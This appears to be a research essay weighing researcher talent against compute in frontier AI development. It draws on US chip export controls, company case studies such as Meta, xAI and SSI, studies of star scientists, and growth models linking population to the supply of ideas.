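If compute were decisive, restricting it should hold a country's companies back. The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. By Dylan Patel's figures, China installed 30 to 35% of the world's new AI compute that year, measured in watts, and the United States installed 45 to 50%. By 2026, China's share had fallen below 10% and the US share had risen to 70%. Wang estimates that the United States now has about seven times as much total compute as China.

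Chinese models did not fall steadily further behind over those four years. Talent alone may not explain this, because the export controls were leaky and companies spent much of the period finding ways around them. Their researchers had less compute than they wanted, but much more than the controls were meant to allow. Patel adds that finance explains part of the fall in China's share, because American investors have been more willing to fund AI startups. Chan likewise attributes the shortage at Chinese startups to both export controls and limited capital.

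A sharper test began on 19 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop companies from evading the chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Two days before the rule was issued, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

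The rule takes away compute but leaves the researchers in place, so it is close to an ideal test of what talent can do without compute. People familiar with Moonshot expect that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between major models from six months to a year or more. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be delayed until 2027. DeepSeek had already begun to ration its compute. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that it was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users.

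Moonshot's forecast is weak evidence about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the company lost 80% of its compute but kept all its staff, the same research would take 1.8 times as long at an elasticity of 2.58, 2.2 times as long at 1, and 3 times as long at 0.5, assuming equal weights and no duplicated work. The forecast of "a year or more" is compatible with all three. Part of the delay would come from the final training run, where researchers cannot replace chips at any elasticity.

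Even the actual delays will be hard to interpret, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation only two months before the rule took effect. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai may help. Both have lost some access to American models, but Moonshot rents its training compute abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls behind Z.ai in 2027, the loss of compute will be the more likely cause. If both slow down equally, the loss of distillation will look more important. But two companies are a tiny sample, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

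The controls could also lose their effect over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the controls reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Patel expects Chinese factories to add 5 to 10 gigawatts' worth of AI chips in 2028, and thinks China could install 50 gigawatts in 2029. If most of those chips were Chinese-made, he thinks the 50 gigawatts would provide about as much computing power as 20 gigawatts of American chips.

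AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* acknowledges that China has "amazing AI talent" but argues that compute will decide the outcome. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the US through 2028. The current gap matches that fairly well, but someone who thinks talent matters more could also have predicted a small gap. The two views differ on whether the gap will grow now that China's alternative sources of compute are closing.

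### Plenty of compute: xAI and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, several of them respected researchers from Google and OpenAI. Its special advantage was how quickly it could build. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis within a few months, and then doubled the number. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines a range of benchmarks. The company was two years old and had used largely known methods and an enormous cluster of chips. This is the strongest case for compute in recent years, though xAI also had talented researchers.

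By the middle of February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought the business. SpaceX now leases compute to rivals. Patel says it has charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, when compute normally costs $10 million to $15 million. Google paid the higher price even though it designs its own chips.

Anthropic can earn more from a megawatt by serving its models than it pays SpaceX in rent. By leasing out compute, SpaceX showed that it expected its own models and research to bring in less than the rent on at least some of its chips. The chips are the same whichever company uses them, so the difference must come from the model, the customers and the sales organisation. Anthropic's researchers deserve part of the credit, but they built the model with a great deal of earlier compute. SpaceX may also have had idle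 chips between training runs, and Patel describes the deals as possibly short-term.

Meta made the clearest attempt to fix a shortage of talent with money. It had the compute, and its Llama models had once led the open-weight field, but Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of around that size, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher's package was worth about $250 million over four years.

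Such pay looks less extravagant next to the price of compute. At Patel's usual prices, a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion, so the $62.5 million a year from a four-year, $250 million package would pay for only four to six megawatts. The salary would pay for itself if the researcher made a gigawatt of compute about half a per cent more productive.

More than a year later, Meta's results were respectable but well short of the lead. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Artificial Analysis did not include Muse Wonder Full, Meta's most capable version, in that comparison, and Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for the new models on agent tasks. Meta also cares about serving billions of people cheaply, and its small Muse Ember model scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's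 cost per task. Moonshot reportedly found Meta's latest models worth distilling.

Meta's experience is evidence against the idea that a rich company can buy its way to the frontier within about 15 months. It is not clear why Meta fell short. The new researchers may have been less valuable than their pay suggested. Or they may have been excellent but had not yet worked together for long, in a company that was reorganising around them. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, and Yann LeCun, its longest-serving AI scientist, left soon afterwards to found a startup. A team's knowledge, such as which settings failed at OpenAI and why, may also be hard to transfer by hiring its members one at a time.

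Meta also kept building compute. Patel describes it as hoarding capacity, and considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX can pay for data centres from their own balance sheets before they have a customer, and decide later whether to use the machines or rent them out. A weak year therefore hurts them less than it would hurt a company that depended on selling its latest model.

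### Small companies of well-known researchers

A few startups have famous researchers but have not made frontier models, which suggests that talent alone is not enough. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has relied most purely on talent, with no products to distract its staff, and has yet to release anything. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while the startup was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, and said Gross was the only member of the company to leave for Meta.

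Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company raised $2 billion before it had a product. Its staff included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models, initially those from Meta and Alibaba. It also published well-regarded research on training methods. But three co-founders soon left: Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

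The histories of SSI and Thinking Machines show how easily talent moves. Unlike a data centre, researchers can leave, and three departures can remove much of what investors in a small research company paid for. The people who left these two companies joined larger ones with far more chips. Neither case proves that talent is worthless without compute. SSI's compute is only now due to grow under its agreement with Nvidia, so its idea has barely been tested, and Thinking Machines chose to sell a tool rather than compete to build the largest model.

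Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, which trained its own language models for a popular chatbot service. In 2024 Google hired him back as part of a licensing deal, and Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models. Although it had attracted millions of users, it did not keep paying to compete in pre-training. Listing talented teams such as DeepSeek but leaving out companies like Character.AI makes scarce compute look less harmful than it usually is.

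### Does compute produce good models, or do good models bring in compute?

In late 2026 the companies with the best models also have the most compute. A good model earns money that buys compute, so this correlation doesn't show that the compute produced the models. Patel's figures show how strong this effect has become. Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts and uses 400 of them to serve customers. At $50 million per megawatt it takes in $20 billion, while all its compute costs $10 billion to $15 billion. Before salaries and other expenses, it has enough left to rent another 300 to 1,000 megawatts. If a weaker model earned only $15 million per megawatt, the company would take in $6 billion and have to raise $4 billion to $9 billion from investors to cover the same compute.

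A modest lead can grow, whatever caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about two gigawatts of compute and were on course to end it with more than five. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, while the two American companies earn more than $100 billion. A company that is short of compute has to limit its users, which makes it harder to earn the money for more chips.

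Anthropic's history shows that talent can come before compute. When a group left OpenAI to found it in 2021, Google had vastly more compute. The founders' reputation attracted investors, whose money bought the chips for the early Claude models, and the success of later models brought in the revenue that now pays for gigawatts of compute. An observer would credit Anthropic's lead to compute if they looked only at 2026, but to a small group of people if they looked only at 2021. The earlier regression on company efficiency cannot distinguish between these explanations.

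Compute also attracts researchers. Wang says in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, much more compute, and the chance to work with other talented people. Researchers want to see whether their ideas work, and at a company without chips they may wait months to find out. America's apparent advantage in talent therefore comes partly from its advantage in compute, and would shrink if the compute went elsewhere.

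There was an early sign of the same effect in reverse in November 2026. Parekh reports that, after the new restrictions, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many of his colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether. One researcher's account is weak evidence that many will leave. But if they do, the Chinese companies will lose researchers because they lost chips, and even this unusually clean experiment will no longer hold talent fixed.

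## Do a few exceptional researchers matter more than many good ones?

A company that loses a tenth of its researchers may lose much more or much less than a tenth of its research output, depending on who leaves. Headcounts don't show this because they count each researcher equally. Research output is highly skewed, with most people producing little and a few producing a great deal. An invented group of 100 researchers illustrates the effect.

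| Number of researchers | Useful findings each | Findings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 |

The typical member of this group produces one finding, but the average is 2.8. One person produces 36% of the total. If the top ten left, the group would lose 68% of its findings, compared with 10% on average if ten members left at random. A second group of 280 people with one finding each would match the first group's output, though by headcount it would have nearly three times as much talent.

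Academic publishing is at least as uneven. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran examined mathematicians who worked mainly in the United States and published at least once between 1978 and 2008. Over those three decades, the most common number of papers was one and the most common number of citations was zero, while the most prolific mathematician published 801 papers.

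One possible reason is that research needs several skills whose effects multiply, as Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) suggests. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of four such skills would be about five times as productive. But publication counts exaggerate differences in ability, because early success brings grants, students and co-authors, which help a scientist publish more.

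If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, a modest improvement in schooling could matter more than a large increase in births, provided it also reached the most able students. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that frontier companies hire only people at least three standard deviations above the average, or about 1.35 in every 1,000 people. Doubling the population would double the number of such people, while raising everyone's ability by half a standard deviation would multiply it by 4.6.

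### When universities lost or gained scientists

To measure how much people contribute, economists have looked for events that changed either a department's scientists or its equipment for reasons unrelated to the department's prospects. Comparing strong departments with weak ones cannot separate the two effects, because good departments attract both good scientists and good equipment.

The closest parallel to the question of talent and compute comes from Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed scientists because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissals to measure the value of people and the bombing to measure the value of facilities. Losing 10% of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run.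 The same percentage loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

Treating these effects as weights in a production function gives people a weight of 80% and buildings 20%. Frontier AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute. Waldinger acknowledges that the result may not apply today, because science now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, but concludes that attracting high-quality scientists may still be money well spent. The effects of losing scientists may also have lasted longer because scientists were harder to replace, rather than because they mattered more to research. After the war, a university could rebuild a laboratory more easily than it could find another leading physicist. An AI company under export controls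 may find chips just as hard to replace.

Losing a scientist may also make others less productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured this effect using deaths among American life scientists. It began with 10,349 elite researchers, about 5% of the field, identified by grants, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research and no older than 67. The study followed their co-authors at American medical schools, 5,267 pairs of elite researcher and co-author in all, and matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose elite co-author had not died.

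After a star researcher's death, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Stars had an average of 47 co-authors, so the combined loss was roughly the output of two to four typical collaborators, in addition to the star's own work. This estimate excludes any effect on students.

Azoulay and colleagues then asked what the collaborators had lost. Close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than others if the star had supplied a skill that an ongoing project needed, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The effect was also no larger when the star was well connected to the main funding agency. It was larger for collaborators who worked on closely related topics and for those whose star was more heavily cited. The most likely explanation is that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

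The German evidence is mixed. According to Borjas and Doran, Waldinger found in earlier work that doctoral students suffered when star scientists left Germany, but that the colleagues who stayed behind were no less productive. The two sets of results are compatible if scientists learn mainly from people who work on the same problems, wherever they are, rather than from nearby colleagues.

Borjas and Doran studied an increase in talent instead of a loss. Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation for decades, with its own specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated and 336 settled in the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. Americans in the Soviet specialities suddenly had new colleagues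 and competitors, while Americans in other fields had few new ones, so Borjas and Doran could compare the two groups.

The immigrants were exceptional, publishing on average 20 more papers than the Americans between 1992 and 2008 and receiving 143 more citations. But Americans whose work overlapped with theirs became less productive. They wrote fewer highly influential papers, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The immigrants roughly made up for the loss with their own papers, but there was no sign that they had greatly increased total output.

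Borjas and Doran attribute this mainly to competition for limited university posts and journal space. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Counting papers may understate the benefit, because better mathematics won't lead to more papers if journals print a fixed number. AI companies can create posts much more easily than universities can, but their researchers compete for compute. If a company hires ten excellent researchers and buys no more chips, they will take computing time from existing staff, and the company will gain only to the extent that the new researchers' experiments are better than the ones they displace.

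### Research taste

The ability to choose better experiments is a large part of research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A simple formula shows why it might multiply the value of compute:

useful findings = p × K/c

Here K is experimental compute, c is the compute used per experiment, and p is the share of experiments that give the company useful information. Doubling p has the same effect as doubling K.

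Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. The very good researcher would need 15 experiments to get three insights. If the ten experiments cost $1 billion, the star's better judgement is worth another $500 million of compute. Hiring more very good researchers would not help, because they would all find the same two insights. That assumption is extreme, since different people usually notice different things, but extra staff do become less useful when they are all interpreting the same few experiments.

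Taste may also reduce the number of experiments a company needs. Most researchers test changes to a model one at a time. A few are said to be good at "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes at once and rely on intuition about which will work together. A successful run makes the separate tests unnecessary, but if it fails, the team may not know which change caused the failure.

The best-known estimate of how much taste varies comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a forecast of how AI might speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version, with a factor of 3.25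 coming from better selection of experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company, with its mixture of researchers, works at the geometric mean of the two versions' speeds, so replacing everyone with the best would speed up its research 2.5 times. Elsewhere in the forecast, they guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their present speed. Together, these guesses imply that replacing everyone with the best would make up for a tenfold cut in compute.

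| Researchers | Speed with full compute | Speed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| All as good as the median | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Present mixture | 1 | 0.4 |
| All as good as the best | 2.5 | 1 |

By these numbers, a company with only the best researchers could lose nine tenths of its compute and still improve its methods as fast as an ordinary frontier company. That would be a strong argument for Safe Superintelligence's strategy. But the company couldn't train as large a model with so little compute, and no company has managed to hire only the best researchers.

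Both numbers rest on weak evidence. The eight friends were not a representative sample, and none had seen a company of either kind. The 40% estimate began as a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because frontier research needs more compute. Multiplying the two guesses also assumes that good researchers keep their whole advantage when they can run few experiments. Their advantage might grow, since choosing experiments well matters more when they are scarce, or shrink, since the researchers would have fewer results to learn from.

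The later AI Futures model uses taste as a direct multiplier on a company's rate of experiments. It gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This is close to the earlier factor of 3.25, but the same group produced both numbers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

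Taste may also be partly a product of compute. Researchers learn what tends to work by seeing the results of many experiments, and this knowledge goes out of date as models and methods change. Two equally able people will therefore differ in taste if one has spent three years at a frontier company and the other at a university with a few dozen chips. When survey respondents think of the best person at their company, they may be crediting that person for knowledge that came from the company's earlier experiments.

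A company could test taste more directly by having researchers predict the results of upcoming experiments and checking who was right. It could also give several researchers equal compute and compare what they find. A fair comparison would need many projects, because one lucky success can make an average researcher look outstanding.

### Should the best researchers work together?

If researchers learn from each other, putting them in one place should make all of them better. Much of what they know has never been written down. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, then a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times about a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, then asked a Soviet visitor and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

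Citations suggest that this was a common experience. English translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades, but Americans had made little use of them. After 1990, Americans could meet people who understood the Soviet papers, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers written before that year rose 40% above its earlier trend, according to Borjas and Doran.

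Good researchers also seem to want to work together. *TiB 173*, an issue of the newsletter Thoughts in Between, describes a study of patents in which differences between inventors explained more than five times as much of the variation in firms' output as differences between the firms' own capabilities. The best predictor of whether a good inventor would move to a firm was the quality of its other inventors. *TiB 173* concluded that Anthropic, then new, had a good chance against OpenAI and DeepMind. The prediction was right, but patents are a rough measure of invention, and Anthropic also needed billions of dollars' worth of chips.

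Compute is another reason to concentrate talent. A researcher who raises the success rate of experiments by 10% adds more at a company that runs 1,000 experiments than at one that runs ten. A given number of chips and people therefore produces the most research when the best researchers work where the most compute is.

The study of star scientists' deaths weakens the argument for gathering researchers in one building, because the benefits of a star were tied more to shared interests than to physical closeness. But academic scientists can discuss their work with anyone, while an AI researcher who exchanges results with a friend at a rival company may be breaking a contract. In the AI industry, the employer therefore largely determines whom a researcher can learn from.

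The main argument against concentration is that similar people have similar ideas. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for the same set of ideas, and each finds a fixed share of those that remain. Suppose there are 100 ideas and each researcher finds a tenth of what is left. The first finds ten, the tenth about four and the twentieth between one and two. The twentieth star researcher is therefore worth much less to a company than the first, even if they are equally able.

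Splitting the researchers between companies does not remove this duplication if the companies keep secrets. In the same example, 20 researchers in one company would find 88 of the 100 ideas. If they worked in two companies of ten that kept their findings secret, each company would find 65 on average, and many of these would be the same. If both companies published everything, each could use all 88, just as if the researchers worked in one company.

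Historical evidence suggests that cutting off the exchange of ideas harms science and technology. During the First World War and the later boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies, scientists on each side lost much of their contact with research on the other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. They conclude that the interruption reduced both basic science and its use in new technology. Secrecy between AI companies is less complete than a wartime break, because employees change jobs and outsiders can learn from a model how it was made. But this secrecy affects the whole industry, and it is likely to grow if more of the best researchers move to companies that do not publish.

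Two groups may also try different approaches. If all leading researchers work together under one director, they may settle on one approach and neglect the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland include a penalty for this lack of diversity in a workforce of AI systems that are copies of one another. They guess that it could reduce the workforce's speed by anything from 5% to about three quarters. A group of top human researchers would be more varied than these copies, but people who trained in the same few laboratories may share many assumptions.

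Eminent scientists can also crowd out other approaches. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that "for every invisible college that contracts following superstar extinction, another might expand", in a passage quoted by MIT News. An invisible college is a loose network of scientists who work on the same topic. Their study followed the star's own collaborators, so it could not detect gains in other networks and may overstate how much science as a whole loses when a star dies.

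### What very high pay shows

Frontier companies act as though a few researchers matter enormously. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the highest-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around $1 million. This pay gap does not necessarily mean that the highest-paid researchers are ten times as productive.

Large differences in pay can come from small differences in ability, as the economist Sherwin Rosen explained. This happens when one person's work can reach a huge market and a larger number of slightly worse people cannot replace that person. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, a margin of little more than 1%, but received far more than 1% more attention and money than the runner-up. The same pattern appears across occupations. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times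 as much as the median actor, while the ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who can serve only one customer at a time.

AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. One improvement can benefit everyone who uses a model, and a shortage of compute for experiments makes it hard to replace good judgement with more staff. As with Meta's pay offers, the reward also depends on how much compute the company has. A researcher who makes experiments 1% more productive is worth about $10 million a year to a company that spends $1 billion on them, while the same researcher is worth about $250 million to one that spends $25 billion.

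High pay can reflect both a researcher's productivity and competition among employers. The researcher's contribution sets the most a company should be willing to pay, but competition determines how much of that the researcher receives. If only one company had a large data centre, it could hire the same person for far less, because no other company could offer nearly as much. Several rich companies that each believe they are in a race will bid the price up, and some may pay partly to keep a researcher away from a rival.

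Companies also pay for things other than talent. Leading researchers often manage teams, and they know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer has not run. Hiring them for that knowledge may help the company catch up, but it adds much less to progress in the field as a whole. Companies can also mistake luck for ability. If 1,000 equally able researchers each had a 10% chance of a major success in any year, on average one would succeed three years in a row by chance, and companies might compete fiercely to hire that person. Meta's expensive hiring had not brought it the lead after more than a year, which shows that a high price does not guarantee a result.

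The pay figures therefore show that companies with a lot of compute expect even small improvements in judgement to be worth a lot, but they are poor evidence of how much researchers' judgement differs. This also weakens the estimates of research taste, because Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason for believing that researchers vary so much.

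## How do population size and age affect the supply of researchers?

A larger population will usually contain more exceptional researchers. Some economists argue that the number of people in the world ultimately determines how fast technology can improve. Birth rates in China and most rich countries are now too low to keep their populations stable, so if these economists are right, progress will eventually slow. Whether the slowdown matters for AI depends largely on how soon it comes.

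### Why more people might produce more ideas

An idea, unlike a machine, can be used by any number of people at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write their spreadsheet program once. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention without adding to the cost of developing it.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history on this observation. In its simplest version, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are:

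Ȧ/A = g × p

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it improves, p is the population and g is the average person's research productivity. Kremer adds that for most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive, and the population grew until it had used up the gain. A larger population then improved technology faster, which made the population grow faster. By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.07% a year between AD 1 and 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth then slowed as people in richer countries had fewer children.

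Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that, at the end of the last ice age, cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so probably by original population. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

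The argument does not apply to countries that exchange ideas. Kremer points out that Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because it had the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere. He also accepts that people may invent less when they are poor, which would help explain why China and India long produced little research for their size. The number of births in a country is therefore a poor predictor of its technology. Births matter more to a country's position in AI if companies keep their methods secret, because the country then depends more on the researchers working there.

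### Why the number of researchers has to keep growing

Kremer's simple equation implies that a larger research workforce should produce faster percentage growth. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this, and proposed a different equation. It resembles the production function for ideas in the earlier discussion of researchers and compute. If people are the only input, R is the number of researchers and β stands for 1 − φ, then

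Ȧ/A = θ × R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve. The growth rate stays constant only if R<sup>λ</sup> and A<sup>β</sup> rise at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, R<sup>λ</sup> grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, A<sup>β</sup> grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

Long-run growth in ideas depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but the percentage gains shrink towards zero. Researchers' share of the population cannot rise for ever, so in the very long run their number can grow only as fast as the population.

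*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how quickly research becomes harder. Its best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

Forty years of doubling every two years is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. With no duplicated work (λ = 1), steady growth requires R to rise in line with A<sup>β</sup>. Research effort rose 18-fold, so 1,000,000<sup>β</sup> = 18 and β is about 0.2. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year, so research effort had to grow by about 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers, the growth rate of density would have halved within about 14 years.

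Chips were among the easier cases. A later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), gives a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for maize and soybean yields. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). That is about 5.5% a year. By Jones's figures, research employment grew more slowly between 2003 and 2018, by 2.1% a year in the United States and 3% a year across the rich countries, China and Russia together. The comparison is loose because Bloom and colleagues adjust their measure of research effort for spending and wages, while the employment figures count people.

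A post in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. If chip density rose a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each researcher was adding about 55,000 times as many transistors as before, and research became harder only in the sense that each percentage gain took more people. For the whole economy, however, a β of 3 means that even absolute improvements became harder. Percentages are more useful for AI companies, because a method that halves the compute needed for training is worth more to a company that spends more.

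The value of β for AI methods is unknown, but a rough calculation shows how little births can matter in the short run. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made pre-training about three times as efficient each year. To sustain that pace, research effort would have to grow by 25% a year if β were 0.2, as it is for chips, or triple every year if β were 1. No country's population grows nearly that fast. Companies can increase research effort this quickly only by buying more experimental compute and attracting people from other work.

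### Growth that came from schooling

Even over several decades, population growth has not been the main source of American economic growth. Jones divides the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950 into the following parts.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
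| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between population growth and a larger research share depends on the value he assumes for the benefits of scale. The main lesson holds for a wide range of values. Every source of growth except population growth must eventually run out, because people cannot spend their whole lives at school and the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100%. If only population growth remained, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year instead of 2%.

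The United States has already made much of the possible gain from expanding schooling. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American adults who had completed four years of college rose from about 5% in 1940 to more than 20% in 1993. The share of workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. Around a third of young Americans now graduate from a four-year college. That share has barely risen since the 1990s, and it cannot rise fourfold because it would exceed 100%.

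Educating each researcher better does not remove the limit either. If a year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, a researcher with 20 years of it is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling. The next generation, with the same 20 years, will have only the same advantage. For education alone to sustain growth, the children of parents with twice the skills would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

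### What happens when the population shrinks?

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what the same equations imply for a falling population. If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η, technology approaches a ceiling:

A* = A<sub>0</sub> × (1 + βg<sub>0</sub>/(λη))<sup>1/β</sup>

Here A<sub>0</sub> is today's level of technology and g<sub>0</sub> is its current growth rate. If technology now improves by 1% a year, the population falls by 1% a year, β is 3 and λ is 1, the ceiling is 4<sup>1/3</sup> (1.59) times today's level. Another plausible pair of values for β and λ gives 1.91. Living standards would level off at 60 to 90% above today's, while the population continued to shrink. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

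By Jones's formula, half of the remaining improvement would take roughly 50 to 75 years at these values, or 85 to 133 years if the population fell by only half a per cent a year. Jones does not present this as a forecast, and says that AI might improve people's ability to find ideas enough to keep living standards rising.

The result also depends on people being the only input to research. If researchers also use compute, and compute keeps growing, research effort can rise while the number of people falls, to the extent that compute can replace people.

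### From births to researchers

A country's supply of new AI researchers depends on several shares as well as its births:

new AI researchers = births × share going to university × share studying science or engineering × share taking a doctorate × share entering AI

The last two terms are shares of the people who reached the previous stage. The formula leaves out migration and people who enter AI without a doctorate. A hypothetical country shows how increases in these shares can offset a fall in births.

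| Births | University | Science or engineering | Doctorate | AI | New AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30% | 30% | 3% | 5% | 1,350 |
| 5 million | 70% | 30% | 3% | 5% | 1,575 |
| 2.5 million | 100% | 30% | 3% | 5% | 1,125 |
| 2.5 million | 100% | 30% | 3% | 10% | 2,250 |

When births halve, the country still gains researchers because many more young people go to university. After births halve again, a total fall of 75%, even sending everyone to university is not enough, because raising the share who go from 30% to 100% can make up for a fall of at most 70%. Beyond that, the country has to raise one of the later shares. In the last row, it doubles the share of new science PhDs who work on AI.

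China is the most important real case. It had 7.92 million births in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* (2026) reports that this was 17% fewer than in 2024. In 2019 there were 14.7 million, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

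In the same year, 10.7 million students began undergraduate courses in China, including those at vocational institutions, and 1.44 million began postgraduate study. Even if every child born in 2025 eventually went to university, they would provide 26% fewer new undergraduates than today's intake. China could fill the gap only with older or foreign students.

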